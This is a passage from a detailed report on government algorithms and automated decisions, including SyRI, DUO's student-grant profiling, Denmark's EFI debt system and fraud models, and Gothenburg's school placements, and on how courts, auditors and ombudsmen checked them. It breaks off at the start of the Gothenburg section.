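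Courts have awarded damages in some individual cases, though usually on a smaller scale. Nextens reported that a court in Limburg granted €6,500 in lost income to a single mother of four whom Toeslagen had refused a payment plan. She had cut her working hours because the state could have seized part of a full-time wage. The Council of State has also continued its new approach, and in June 2022 it again found a full recovery disproportionate, in a case annotated by Jongkind and Drahmann (2022).

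Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2020, led to less compensation per person than the Dutch scandal but more findings against individuals. Software compared old benefit payments with yearly tax data, spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, and treated the difference as a debt. This wrongly affected about 470,000 people, many of whom had worked irregularly. Under a class action settlement approved in 2021, the government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, a few hundred dollars per person. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission reported in 2023 on the conduct of named ministers and senior officials, and referred some individuals to other authorities in a sealed chapter. A year later the public service commissioner found that twelve current and former officials, including two heads of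 department, had breached the code of conduct.

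## Dutch controls on algorithms: SyRI, student grants and the public register

Parents in the childcare benefits affair could go to court only after the agency had ruled against them, and each had to bring their own case. Dutch law also lets campaigners sue over a whole system, and auditors can inspect software while an agency is still using it. Both checks are of limited use unless outsiders can see how the software selects people, which Dutch agencies have been reluctant to show.

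### How SyRI selected people

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, combined records from different agencies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It grew out of earlier experiments. In a project that began in 2005, officials compared welfare recipients' water consumption with their registered living situation in 65 municipalities. SyRI itself received a statutory basis in 2014. According to the judgment that ended it, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the system worked roughly like this:

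1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the minister of social affairs to run SyRI, in practice on a particular neighbourhood.
2. A data office linked their files and replaced the names with codes.
3. A risk model gave points for each warning sign. Rarer signs earned more points, and people above a fixed threshold became potential hits.
4. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate decoded the hits, removed those that looked false, and selected the people on whom the agencies would receive a risk report.

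The State gave the example of someone who draws social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance for married couples. The law listed 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them. A risk report could stay on file for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it. The government announced each project in its official gazette. People could also ask whether there was a report on them, but only if they knew that SyRI existed.

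### Why secrecy decided the SyRI case

An agency's choice to use software is not a "decision" in Dutch administrative law. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, a survey of the Dutch rules on automation, explain that anyone who objects to a system as such must therefore go to the civil courts. In March 2018 a coalition did so. It included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy organisations, a group defending the privacy of psychotherapists' clients, a national council of benefit clients and two writers. The trade union federation FNV joined later. The court found the claims of the client council and the two writers inadmissible but heard the others.

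The coalition relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if the law provides for it and it is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as the country's economic wellbeing. The court looked mainly at necessity, which requires a fair balance between the aim and the damage to privacy.

The court agreed with the State that fraud was a serious problem and that linking files was a suitable way to fight it. It also rejected the argument that SyRI had to be shown to work before the government could use it.

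The State lost because it would not disclose the risk model. It argued that people would adapt their behaviour if they knew the warning signs. It also said that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts and did not learn from data. The court could not verify this or tell whether the model put poor people or immigrants at a disadvantage. Such a disadvantage was a real possibility because the State had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. Nobody proved that SyRI discriminated, but the court held that without insight into the model, or other compensating safeguards, the law could not ensure that the intrusion was proportionate.

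This does not require a state to publish every fraud indicator. An independent body that checked each project in advance might have been enough. SyRI had only a steering group, whose advice was not binding and whose members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud.

On 5 February 2020 the court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect for the organisations that had won the case or for the people whose interests they represent. The State did not appeal, and SyRI ended after five projects under the law. The claimants never saw the model. The court refused to order its disclosure because they could seek it through the administrative courts.

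The court found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even if no investigation or sanction followed. This makes it harder for an agency to argue that risk selection is harmless until an official acts on it. The court did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR.

### AERIUS: choices, data and assumptions

The Council of State had already dealt with an opaque program in 2017. The program, AERIUS, calculates how much nitrogen a farm or other source deposits on protected nature areas. Authorities used it when deciding on permits, and environmental campaigners who challenged permits for livestock farms had trouble checking the results.

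On 17 May 2017 the Council ruled that authorities must disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind such decisions fully, promptly and on their own initiative. Otherwise the decision is a black box, and only the government's side knows how it came about. In *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* ("Automated decision-making in environmental law"), Benhadi (2019) complained that legal writers had ignored this part of the ruling.

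A second AERIUS ruling in July 2018 made the duty more manageable. As Verboeket and van den Brink explain, it applies mainly to data that the user enters for the particular case, such as the number of cows and the type of barn on a farm. The authority need not publish the whole standard dataset with every permit, but must provide the relevant parts to anyone who needs them for an appeal. In August 2018 the Supreme Court treated electronic data relevant to a dispute as part of the case file, which the authority has to hand over unless it has compelling reasons for secrecy.

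The Council sensibly included "choices". RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment, found that AERIUS calculated correctly, but it found no justification for several policy decisions to use higher emission figures in AERIUS than in other government work. A campaigner given only the formula and the data would see that the calculation was correct and might never ask who had chosen the figures.

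The duty does little to help a resident of a SyRI neighbourhood or a student chosen for a home visit, because neither has a decision to appeal.

### Three risk factors for student fraud

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. Some students claim it while still living at home. From 2012 DUO used a risk profile to decide whom to check. It scored students on their type of education, age and the distance between their address and their parents'. Vocational students got the highest risk scores, followed by students at universities of applied sciences and then those at research universities. Staff then chose students from the resulting risk groups, and inspectors visited their homes. Students who failed the check had to repay money and usually pay a fine as well.

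None of the three factors refers to ethnicity. Journalists from Investico, NOS op 3 and the Hoger Onderwijs Persbureau asked lawyers about their clients in these cases. According to a report for DUO by Algorithm Audit, a foundation that examines algorithms, the lawyers said that 367 of 376 clients (97.6%) had a migration background. The figure covers only students who had hired a lawyer, not everyone DUO checked. It still led the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, to stop the profile in June 2023, and DUO switched to random checks.

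The consultancy PwC then investigated for the ministry. It had no data on individual students' backgrounds, so it used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood. The government's response, *Kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), quotes PwC's main finding that DUO had probably checked applicants from neighbourhoods with a high share of such residents more often than the risk profile alone would predict. Dijkgraaf concluded that this was indirect discrimination and apologised on behalf of the government.

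In May 2024, better data became available from the national statistics office, which had linked students' actual backgrounds to DUO's records for several years between 2014 and 2022. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias") used these data to test whether the three factors acted as proxies for a migration background, and whether later steps increased the bias. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), Dijkgraaf told parliament that the bias seemed "even more pronounced than we thought".

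After the profile had sorted the students, officials chose among them by hand, and this human review increased the bias through prejudice, or at least unexamined habit. DUO had been warned, but nobody changed the model. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that it was known in 2010 that staff mainly selected vocational students with "a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for home visits.

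DUO also had the means to test its own profile. In 2014 and 2017 it had checked random samples of students living away from home, and such samples show how common misuse is among students the profile would have ignored. DUO looked into the matter only after the press reports, and found that the statistical link between type of education and misuse was too weak to justify using that factor.

In November 2024 the data protection authority found that the profile had indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. According to Computable, the authority saw no objective justification for the criteria, which made DUO's processing of the students' data unlawful.

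### Repaying students who had not appealed

That same month Dijkgraaf's successor, Eppo Bruins, announced that the government would repay more than 10,000 current and former students, including those who had never objected or appealed. He reserved €61 million for the repayments. The announcement came 17 months after the first press reports. In the childcare benefits affair, more than three years passed between the ombudsman's critical report and the promise of €30,000 to every wrongly accused parent.

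The student cases were easier to resolve than the childcare claims in several ways. DUO knew whom it had checked and how much it had reclaimed, so it did not need to wait for people to apply. It had also selected all the students unlawfully, so the government could refund them without establishing where each one had been living years earlier. The childcare claims had to be assessed individually because each family's losses were different. The student reserve comes to about €6,000 per person, far less than many of the childcare debts. Politicians had probably also learned from the childcare affair how much harm delay can do, though that is hard to prove.

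Refunding students quickly meant not separating those who had lived at home from those who had not, and a refund does little for someone who left college because of the debt. For sums of this size, quick refunds still seem better than years of individual assessment.

### The Court of Audit's nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines government spending and operations and does not need a complaint to start an investigation. In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), it found that the algorithms it had examined were not black boxes, and recommended that citizens should know where to ask questions about them. It then drew up a set of basic requirements covering governance, data, privacy, IT security and ethics. Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) gives the results of applying them:

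| System | Met all basic requirements? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Medical fitness to drive | Yes | |
| Matching traffic fines to number plates | Yes | |
| Alerts for checking welfare payments | Yes | |
| Housing benefit | No | Weak IT controls |
| State pension applications | No | Weak IT controls |
| Covid support for businesses | No | Weak IT controls |
| Police forecasts of crime locations | No | No check for bias |
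| Search for earlier registration of foreigners | No | Outsourced without clear responsibilities |
| Quality of passport photos | No | Agency could not verify the results itself |

Toeslagen runs the housing benefit system. The auditors worried about the passport photo system because its software could discriminate by wrongly rejecting some people's photos, and the agency could not have noticed.

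The auditors deliberately chose systems that they thought likely to have problems, according to the full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022). Their finding that two thirds were deficient therefore cannot be applied to government software as a whole. Four of the nine systems made some decisions automatically, and all four were technically simple. For example, the system for Covid support approved low-risk applications without an official, and businesses received the money within five days. The auditors also warned that switching software off has risks. When the Social Insurance Bank switched off a tool for assessing personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of misuse.

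An audit like this can reveal a fault that no individual would notice, such as an agency not knowing which of its staff can access the data. But the Court of Audit can only recommend changes. It called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying because they seemed at odds with the state secretary's promise to act. The nine systems it audited also did not include DUO's risk profile, which DUO used for another year, until journalists began calling lawyers.

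### The algorithm register in 2026

The Dutch government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022. Agencies sort their entries into high-risk AI systems, "impactful" algorithms and others they choose to publish. Impactful algorithms are roughly those that have legal effects on people or influence how the government classifies or approaches them. An entry gives the algorithm's category and shows whether the agency has assessed its effects on privacy or human rights.

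Registration is still voluntary in law, according to Verboeket and van den Brink. They report that in 2024 the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government, 120 of them in use, and found that many were missing from the register. Agencies had made no impact assessment for more than half of the 433.

Ministries have since promised parliament that they will fill the gaps, but progress has been uneven. By 2025 customs had published all 48 of its impactful algorithms. The tax authority had dealt with 39 of 84, and Toeslagen planned to publish its own in 2026. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment reported that the Social Insurance Bank had registered every high-risk or impactful algorithm it knew of, while the office that alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments still had five to add.

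Central government is supposed to register all its risk selection tools by the end of December 2026, according to a letter that two state secretaries sent to parliament in July, *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (DG Digitaliseringsbeleid Samenleving en Overheid, 2026). Agencies must also mention automated risk selection in their privacy statements by then. They may leave out of the register any selection criteria that fraudsters could exploit. The deadline does not apply to municipalities, which account for most of the entries so far.

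Someone such as a student facing a home visit can use a register entry to confirm that the agency uses a risk model and to see what the model is for. That may help them request their personal data or ask a lawyer the right question. They cannot learn from the entry whether or why the model selected them, and they cannot contest the selection through the register. Parliament has asked the government to tell people in the decision itself when automated risk selection preceded it, and how to object. In July the state secretaries were still waiting for a study of the general administrative law before deciding on this.

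The exception for selection criteria could make the register much less useful. It rests on the argument that people who know the criteria can evade them, which the State also used to keep the SyRI model secret. That argument is sometimes weak. Students cannot change their age, and few would have moved from a vocational college to a university to avoid an inspector if DUO had published its three factors. But a teacher or lawyer who read the entry could have asked whether vocational students really cheat more.

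### Did the court victories change anything?

Just after the SyRI judgment, OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* called it a clear victory for the plaintiffs and for residents of the targeted neighbourhoods. A later, much gloomier article on the same site, *Hollow rights victories?*, argued that the government was repeating the approach with a bill that critics called "Super-SyRI", which would let agencies and private parties pool even more data to fight serious crime. It also argued that cases about individual systems do not change a political climate in which officials treat poor people and immigrants as suspects.

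A former student interviewed for Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) ("Reckless risk profiling") said she was similarly disappointed. She had thought the government was getting tougher on discrimination, then learned how badly things were going at an organisation as large as DUO.

The best reply to the critics is the text of the "Super-SyRI" law, which parliament passed in 2024. As Verboeket and van den Brink describe it, a person must check that the software has produced a result carefully before the partnership of agencies passes it on. The partnership must explain its indicators or underlying logic to the public, correct errors in the source files and report them to the agency that supplied the data. The law also bans algorithms whose results nobody can trace or verify. The rules for SyRI included no comparable duty to explain its model. The judgment seems to have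 made it harder for the government to link data in secret, though it did not stop the linking itself.

The critics' argument is stronger for systems that nobody had challenged in court. The new law covers only the partnerships it designates, not a profile that a single agency runs alone. DUO kept using its profile for more than three years after the SyRI judgment, because a ruling on one statute did not require other agencies to examine their own software.

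## Denmark: debt collection, property valuation and benefit control

In September 2015 the Danish tax authority, then called SKAT, shut down the software that collected debts for the whole public sector, just after the government's lawyers advised that parts of the collection were unlawful. The software had been running for two years, and the parliamentary ombudsman had asked about its legality eight years before the launch. Officials are still sorting out the debts. Still, the government found the fault itself and stopped, which is encouraging compared with the Netherlands, where ministers mostly learned about their faulty systems from journalists, campaigners and courts.

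Two other Danish systems are harder to judge. The tax administration values homes with a statistical model, and owners cannot appeal its provisional results. Udbetaling Danmark, the agency that pays out most benefits, uses models to choose which recipients to check for fraud and has not let outsiders test them.

### One system for every public debt

People in Denmark can owe public bodies money for unpaid tax, police fines, nursery fees, student loans or child maintenance. Several authorities used to collect these debts separately. The tax administration took over collection in November 2005, as the tax minister explained in a reply to parliament (Bruus and Rønning-Andersson, 2024, *SAU Alm.del*). The government wanted to replace ten IT systems with one by mid-2007 and expected one-off IT costs of about 50 million kroner (€7 million).

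SKAT launched the first part of the new system, EFI (*Et Fælles Inddrivelsessystem*, "one common collection system"), in September 2013, six years late. EFI used income data to estimate what each debtor could afford. It could then impose a payment plan, order an employer to withhold part of the debtor's wages, or deduct the debt from money the state owed the debtor, such as a tax refund. A linked system, DMI, recorded what each debtor owed.

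Debts to the Danish state generally expire after three years unless the authority interrupts the period, for example by deciding to withhold wages. Collection software must therefore have the correct expiry date for every claim and recognise the events that restart the period.

If a parent left a nursery bill of 4,000 kroner unpaid in 2009 and the authorities did nothing to interrupt the limitation period, the claim expired in 2012. EFI could still deduct the 4,000 kroner from a tax refund of 5,000 kroner due in 2014, and no official would check whether the debt existed. Accenture, a consultancy that analysed EFI for the tax ministry from February to September 2015, found that 3.9% of all claims in the system had expired according to the system's own records. EFI deducted these claims from people's refunds anyway.

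The true share may have been higher, because the records were also unreliable. Gældsstyrelsen (2019), the debt agency that later took over the work, explained that data errors could make an expired debt look new or keep a bankrupt company listed as a debtor. EFI also treated a payment made under protest as restarting the limitation period, so paying a disputed debt could appear to extend it.

### What the government's lawyers found

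The most detailed account of the faults is *Rapport om legalitetsanalyse af EFI-delsystemfunktionaliteter* (2015), a legal review that the tax ministry commissioned from Kammeradvokaten, the law firm that acts as the government's legal adviser. The firm's lawyers had only a few weeks and examined four areas: ability to pay, expiry, forced payment plans and wage withholding. They rated each fault by how serious it was and how many cases it affected.

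| What EFI did | Why this was a problem | Cases affected |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated the ability to pay of everyone it had on file, including people who had never had a debt | Breach of data protection law | Many |
| Used income data that were out of date or incomplete | Contrary to the rules on ability to pay | Many |
| Deducted expired debts from payments to the debtor | The state no longer had a claim | More than a medium number |
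| Imposed payment plans without first hearing the debtor | Made the decisions invalid in principle | Many |
| Withheld more wages than it had announced | The debtor could not object in time | Few |
| Kept withholding wages after the debtor had paid | No debt remained, though SKAT refunded the excess | Probably few |
| Charged a fee for restarting wage withholding | No legal basis | Probably few |

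The missing hearing is the most telling fault in the table. Danish law often requires an authority to show people the facts it intends to rely on and let them comment before it decides. EFI had no such step for forced payment plans. The rule is so important that a breach normally makes the decision invalid, so the lawyers concluded that, as a starting point, all of EFI's decisions on forced payment plans were invalid. The omission was in the system's design, so it affected every plan EFI imposed, whereas an official who forgets to hear a debtor affects only one decision.

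SKAT tried to repair some faults by hand, with mixed results. Debtors who thought EFI had overestimated what they could afford could send in a household budget, but the software could not process budgets and stopped collecting, so officials had to take over. By the summer of 2015 they were behind on about 4,000 budgets, the oldest from June 2014, and were dealing with the newest first. The lawyers warned that this manual work was also a considerable source of error.

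The lawyers also had trouble finding out what EFI did, because SKAT had little or no up-to-date documentation and no overall picture of which decisions the system made when it handled cases automatically. They had to interview staff in workshops and run test cases. This is a more basic failure than a missing log, because SKAT was issuing binding decisions without knowing how the system reached them.

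EFI collected some debts that people no longer owed, and it also lost public money by failing to collect debts that others could have paid. It often calculated a debtor's ability to pay but did not use the result, and many debts lapsed while SKAT waited for functions the system lacked. According to DKNYT, a news service on local government, SKAT unintentionally let almost 900 million kroner of tax debt expire, along with nearly 300 million owed to other state bodies and 85 million owed to municipalities.

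### Who noticed, and who paid

The *Report on SKAT's management of arrears* (2014) by Rigsrevisionen, the state's audit office, described rising arrears, uncertainty about the total and significant problems after EFI's launch. The ministry then ordered the analyses by Accenture and Kammeradvokaten, and stopped all automatic collection after reading them.

As usual, appeals were a weak check on system-wide errors. A debtor who was put on a payment plan without being consulted could not know that the same had happened to everyone. Expired debts were even harder to spot, because few people know when a nine-year-old parking fine lapses and the tax office's letter looked official.

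In 2016 the tax minister, Karsten Lauritzen, demanded 692 million kroner from KMD, one of the companies that had supplied EFI. CPH Post's *Danish tax authority demands huge compensation figure from IT firm* (2016) quotes his letter, in which he conceded that SKAT was partly responsible. KMD called the demand unreasonable. A payment from KMD to the state would not have compensated a debtor who had lost a tax refund.

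### How Denmark now treats uncertain debts

After closing EFI, the tax administration kept using DMI, the accounting system behind it, and relied largely on manual work. It also built a new system, PSRM, for about 1.3 billion kroner, and has used it since 2019. Claims enter PSRM only if they meet stricter data requirements. Officials lock a claim if they cannot establish that it is still valid, and may not collect it until the doubt is resolved.

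This reverses EFI's practice of collecting first. By 2018, a clean-up and an extraordinary write-off had reduced locked claims from 55% to 43% of the debt by value. The next year, Gældsstyrelsen reported that its staff had checked and released 325,000 claims worth 4.1 billion kroner. But doubtful claims kept arriving. Rigsrevisionen (2022) found that 34% of the claims sent for collection in 2021 from the ministry's largest tax account system had been locked because of doubts about their validity or suspected data errors. The fault lay in the records of the office that had billed the tax, not with the debt collectors.

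At the end of 2025, ten years after EFI closed, public authorities were owed 177.1 billion kroner (about €24 billion). According to Rigsrevisionen's *Revisionen af statens forvaltning i 2025* (2026), an audit of how the ministries were run, the tax ministry was not collecting 20.1 billion of this, or about 11%, because it lacked the information to be sure that doing so was lawful.

The cost to the state is smaller than the face value of the debt suggests. A year earlier, 15.4 billion kroner of debt to the state itself was especially uncertain, but the ministry put the realistic value of those claims at only 2.1 billion (Rigsrevisionen, *Revisionen af statsregnskabet for 2024*, 2025). Many debtors could not pay even if every record were perfect. The ministry expected to recover 41.3 billion of the 156.9 billion kroner owed to the state at the end of 2025 (Rigsrevisionen, *Revisionen af statsregnskabet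 for 2025*, 2026).

The ministry lost more by giving up some collection methods. It could not withhold wages through DMI until the end of 2024. Rigsrevisionen calculated that the ministry could have collected up to 4 billion kroner more in 2022 alone if it had used wage withholding and instalment plans in the old system. The unlawful automation therefore cost not only debtors but also people who pay their taxes on time.

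Locking a claim protects debtors but can also stop them from paying it off. Any payment towards a locked debt is locked too, and the agency must return it unless it can settle the doubt within a statutory deadline. Bruus and Rønning-Andersson acknowledged that this had kept some people from clearing their debts, and pointed to a June 2023 political agreement meant to solve the problem. Someone who wants a clean record before applying for a mortgage may find this nearly as frustrating as a wrong deduction.

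Debtors still have to find some of EFI's errors themselves. The Danish Debt Collection Agency (Gældsstyrelsen) warns on its website that the overview of a person's debt may include amounts that are miscalculated or have expired. It reviews old debts and writes to people if it finds a mistake, but it reopens a case on its own initiative only if it has collected at least 3,000 kroner (€400). The parent with the nursery bill would get 4,000 kroner back, unless the agency used the money to reduce another debt. If the bill had been 2,500 kroner, the parent would have had to discover the error alone. The limit saves staff time, but the agency's computers could presumably find many of the smaller cases as easily as the larger ones.

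### Homes valued by a model

Danish homeowners pay one tax on the value of their home and another on the value of the land. The government stopped making new valuations in 2013 after the state auditors found the old ones badly inaccurate, and for years it taxed people on outdated figures. It then created a valuation agency, Vurderingsstyrelsen, and had a new statistical model built.

The model estimates what a home would sell for from recent sales of similar homes nearby, adjusting for differences in size, age, building type and location, such as the distance to the coast or a railway. Most of the facts about the building come from a national register, which shows floor area and year of construction but not whether the kitchen is new or the cellar damp. The model also has fewer comparable sales to use in areas where few homes are sold or where neighbouring homes differ a lot.

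Land is harder to value because empty plots rarely come up for sale in built-up areas. The model estimates what the plot would sell for with a standard new house on it, then subtracts the cost of building that house. This method magnifies errors. Suppose the plot with its standard house is worth 4 million kroner and the house would cost 3 million to build, so the land is worth 1 million. If the model overestimates the total by 10%, at 4.4 million, it values the land at 1.4 million, which is 40% too high.

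In September 2023 Vurderingsstyrelsen published provisional valuations for about 1.7 million homes. Software had produced them, and no official had reviewed the individual homes. Newspapers soon found similar houses on the same street with very different values, and homes valued far from what their owners had recently paid. The government acknowledged errors but still based new property taxes on the provisional figures from January 2024, with the taxes to be adjusted once each owner received a final valuation.

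Owners can appeal a final valuation but not a provisional one. The government excluded provisional valuations because, if even 5% of owners had appealed, the appeals board would have received 85,000 cases about figures that the agency intended to replace. Tax law also gives owners a safety margin by taxing only 80% of the valuation.

Owners have to pay the tax now, even though the valuation is provisional. The agency took years to issue final valuations for 2020, so owners could reasonably expect a long wait. They can tell the agency about an obvious mistake, but they depend on its goodwill to correct it. Without appeals, the agency also loses the most useful thing they supply, which is reasoned complaints from people who know the building. Even after the final valuation, the board normally changes the figure only if it is wrong by more than 20%. That tolerance is sensible for an estimate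 of a market price but harder to defend when the error is in the floor area.

Meanwhile, the state was paying for appeals capacity it did not fully use. Rigsrevisionen found that members of the valuation appeals board received a fixed amount however many cases they handled. Paying them per case, as the state pays members of the ordinary tax appeals board, would have saved about 85 million kroner between 2022 and 2025. The board was probably underused because few cases reached it while so many final valuations were outstanding. Its members could have spent some of their idle time on the worst errors in provisional valuations, such as valuations more than double a recent sale price.

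EFI's faults were mostly breaches of clear rules, which a lawyer could find by following a test case through the system. A valuation model can comply with every rule and still be wrong about a particular house. Checking it requires comparing large numbers of valuations with later sale prices, then looking separately at the homes the model handles worst, because the national average error can look acceptable even when nearly everyone in one village pays too much.

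### Choosing whom to investigate for benefit fraud

Parliament set up Udbetaling Danmark in 2012 to pay benefits that the municipalities had handled until then, including pensions, child allowances, housing benefit and maternity pay. ATP, a pension and benefits organisation, runs it under a mandate from the government. A joint data unit links registers and looks for signs that someone is receiving money they are not entitled to.

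Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) is the most thorough outside investigation of this work. According to Amnesty, the unit merges data on millions of residents, including the family members and housemates of people on benefits. The data cover citizenship, place of birth, changes of address, family relationships, the condition of the home, work, income, tax, health and education. Models then produce a list of cases that raise questions, which the agency calls an *undringsliste*, and officials investigate the people on it. In 2019 the agency was reported to be using about 60 models.

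Amnesty's criticism focuses on models that search for unusual circumstances. One, "Really Single", is meant to predict whether people who receive benefits at the single rate actually live with a partner, taking account of unusual household and housing patterns. This may well catch fraud, but it could also flag a married couple who live apart because one of them is disabled, or an immigrant family with three generations in one flat. Another, "Model Abroad", is meant to identify people with ties to countries outside the European Economic Area who may have left Denmark while still drawing benefits.

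Some of this information is clearly relevant, because several Danish benefits depend on living alone or living in Denmark, and the agency has to check these facts. But a tie to another country is weak evidence that someone has moved there. Most people with relatives in Lebanon live where they say they live. Even if a model correctly predicts that a group has a slightly higher rate of error, most of the group members it selects for inspection can still be innocent.

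Amnesty asked for the code and data and proposed a joint audit. The agency refused full access but supplied redacted documentation for some models. It also denied that using citizenship means processing sensitive data, much as the Dutch government had defended its own nationality indicator.

Without the data, Amnesty could not measure whether the models select immigrants, disabled people or poor households more often than others in the same circumstances. It also could not calculate how many of the people selected had done nothing wrong, or compare the models with a random check. In its summary, Amnesty nevertheless refers to discriminatory effects that result from the algorithms, while its chapter on the subject has a more cautious title and describes a heightened risk. The caution is justified, because Amnesty shows that the models use information that could easily lead to discrimination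 and that the agency will not let anyone outside check whether it does, but not how large the effect is.

The interviews are similarly limited as evidence about the models, though they are good evidence of how fraud control affects people. Benefit recipients and organisations that represent them described stress, anxiety and a feeling of being constantly watched. But Danish authorities also find suspected fraud through repeated reassessments by municipalities, reports from the police and tax authorities, and anonymous tips from neighbours. A person under investigation usually cannot tell whether a model or one of these other sources prompted the investigation.

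Udbetaling Danmark replies that a model only flags a case, and that an official examines it and decides. This safeguard means nobody loses a benefit merely for being on the list, but it does not answer the complaint about selection. People on the list have to explain their private lives to an official, while others with identical claims do not. The Dutch court in the SyRI case had already held that a risk report can significantly affect private life before anyone acts on it. The official also sees only the cases the model picked, so even perfect decisions in those cases would not correct a biased selection.

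The agency also denies that it engages in social scoring, which the AI Act bans. Amnesty thinks the ban probably applies. The answer depends largely on whether the information used has a real connection to the benefit. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines cite a welfare agency that predicts fraud from unrelated facts, such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse, as an example of banned scoring. A model that compares a declared address with electricity use would be much less likely to fall under the ban than one that gives weight to a place of birth. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these the Danish models more closely resemble, because the agency keeps their details secret.

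Denmark could settle the factual dispute fairly easily, because its registers already contain the origin, household and income of every resident. The national statistics office could link them to the agency's lists and to the outcomes of investigations, then publish only the totals, much as its Dutch counterpart did for the student grant checks. Fraudsters would learn nothing useful from a table showing how often each group was selected and how often officials then found an error.

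### The ombudsman's rule on public IT systems

The Danish parliamentary ombudsman has argued since at least 2005 that authorities must build the requirements of administrative law into an IT system while they design it. EFI was an early test of this idea, documented in Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Overholdelse af forvaltningsretlige krav i forbindelse med udviklingen af SKATs IT-system, EFI* (2014).

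In May 2005, after reading the bill that announced the new collection system, the ombudsman wrote to the tax ministry on his own initiative to ask how it would keep the system within the law. He had repeatedly found public IT systems that broke basic rules. In an investigation of 75 police cases about unpaid fines, for example, he could not establish from the files whether the police had heard the people concerned or had properly explained most of the decisions.

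| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2005 | The ministry replies that it is too early to give details |
| December 2007 | The ombudsman has heard nothing more and sends a reminder |
| February 2008 | The ministry promises special attention to the law in the design phase |
| September 2013 | SKAT launches the first part of EFI |
| March 2014 | The ministry describes how EFI will comply, and admits that nobody seems to have documented this during development |
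| August 2014 | The ombudsman criticises the delay and closes the case |
| September 2015 | Kammeradvokaten finds that EFI breaks the law |

The ombudsman had asked the right question at the right time but, with hindsight, was wrong to accept the answer. The ministry vouched for the legality of EFI once it was complete, and he saw no immediate grounds to dispute this. He said that only individual cases could show whether the system followed the rules. A year later, in a review he learned of from the newspapers, the lawyers found that EFI imposed payment plans without giving debtors a prior hearing, although hearings were among the safeguards he had raised in 2005.

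His successive statements have turned the idea into a fairly precise standard. The fullest version is in Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Opgradering af Skatteforvaltningens ESDH-system* (2022), on an upgrade of the tax administration's document system. Before building a system, an authority should:

- list every type of case and process that the system will cover
- identify the rules for those cases, both on procedure, such as hearings and reasons, and on substance, such as any duty to use discretion, and consider whether the law needs changing to suit automation
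- work out how the system will follow those rules along every path a case might take
- have lawyers available in all important phases, from the specification to the tests

The authority remains responsible even if it buys a standard product. After launch, it should check whether the system applies the law as intended. It must also consider how the system interacts with other systems, because a lawful program can produce an unlawful decision when it uses another program's data.

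For EFI, the third item would have meant tracing a payment plan on paper from start to finish and checking what the law requires at each step. The missing hearing would have been hard to overlook. Fixing it then would have taken a meeting and a few lines in the specification.

The rule is an interpretation of existing administrative law, and the ombudsman cannot enforce it. In 2014 he therefore asked the finance ministry what it would do about the problem across government. He suspected that earlier reforms of state IT projects had concentrated on budgets, deadlines and risk and had left out the law (Folketingets Ombudsmand, *Overholdelse af forvaltningsretlige krav ved indførelse af nye offentlige IT-systemer*, 2014). The finance and justice ministries agreed that authorities needed guidance and added passages to the government's manuals on drafting laws, running IT projects and designing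 online services. In a note, the justice ministry (Justitsministeriet) told authorities that the basic rules apply whether an official or a computer handles the case, and warned that these rules tend to be overlooked in new IT projects.

There is some evidence that this changed how authorities work. Before the tax administration upgraded its document system in 2021, it mapped its procedures and checked the old system against the law. It found that the old system could not delete personal data as the law required, and that staff did not always file relevant documents. It also made compliance a condition for choosing the new system. This is roughly what the ombudsman had asked the same ministry to do for EFI. But he did not test whether the new system complied in practice, and a system that stores documents is much simpler than one that decides what people owe.

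In 2012, 2016, 2019 and 2021, the ombudsman criticised public IT systems that made it hard for people to have someone else represent them. Effective guidance should have prevented at least the problems criticised in 2019 and 2021. In December 2023 the Institut for Menneskerettigheder, Denmark's national human rights institution, found that authorities still paid too little attention to basic rights when developing digital services, and called on the government and parliament to tighten the requirements.

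On balance, the rule has had a modest effect. It gave authorities a usable checklist and made it harder for them to plead ignorance, but an authority that ignores the checklist can still launch its system. A duty to publish the legal analysis before launch, or to obtain approval from someone outside the project, would have been harder for the tax ministry to put off for nine years.

The rule also fits EFI better than it fits the fraud models, which select people before any decision is made. A designer who lists the rules on hearings, reasons and appeals may therefore find that none of them applies at that stage.

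## Sweden: Gothenburg's school placements in court

A child wrongly given a school place keeps another child out, whereas cancelling a Danish debtor's expired nursery bill takes nothing from other debtors. In spring 2020, Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, used new software to assign about 12,000 children to municipal schools. Parents found the results on the city's website on 30 April, and many thought there had been a mistake.

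One of them was Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who researches digital transformation at the University of Gothenburg. She sued the city and describes the case in a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), edited by Vinge and Fjaestad. Most of what is publicly known about the lawsuit comes from her, so it is one party's account, but the city's documents confirm that the placements went badly wrong.

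### How the software placed children

In earlier years, administrators had assigned the places using spreadsheets. The new system took each child's address, the parents' preferred schools, the schools' addresses and the number of free places, and produced all the placements at once.

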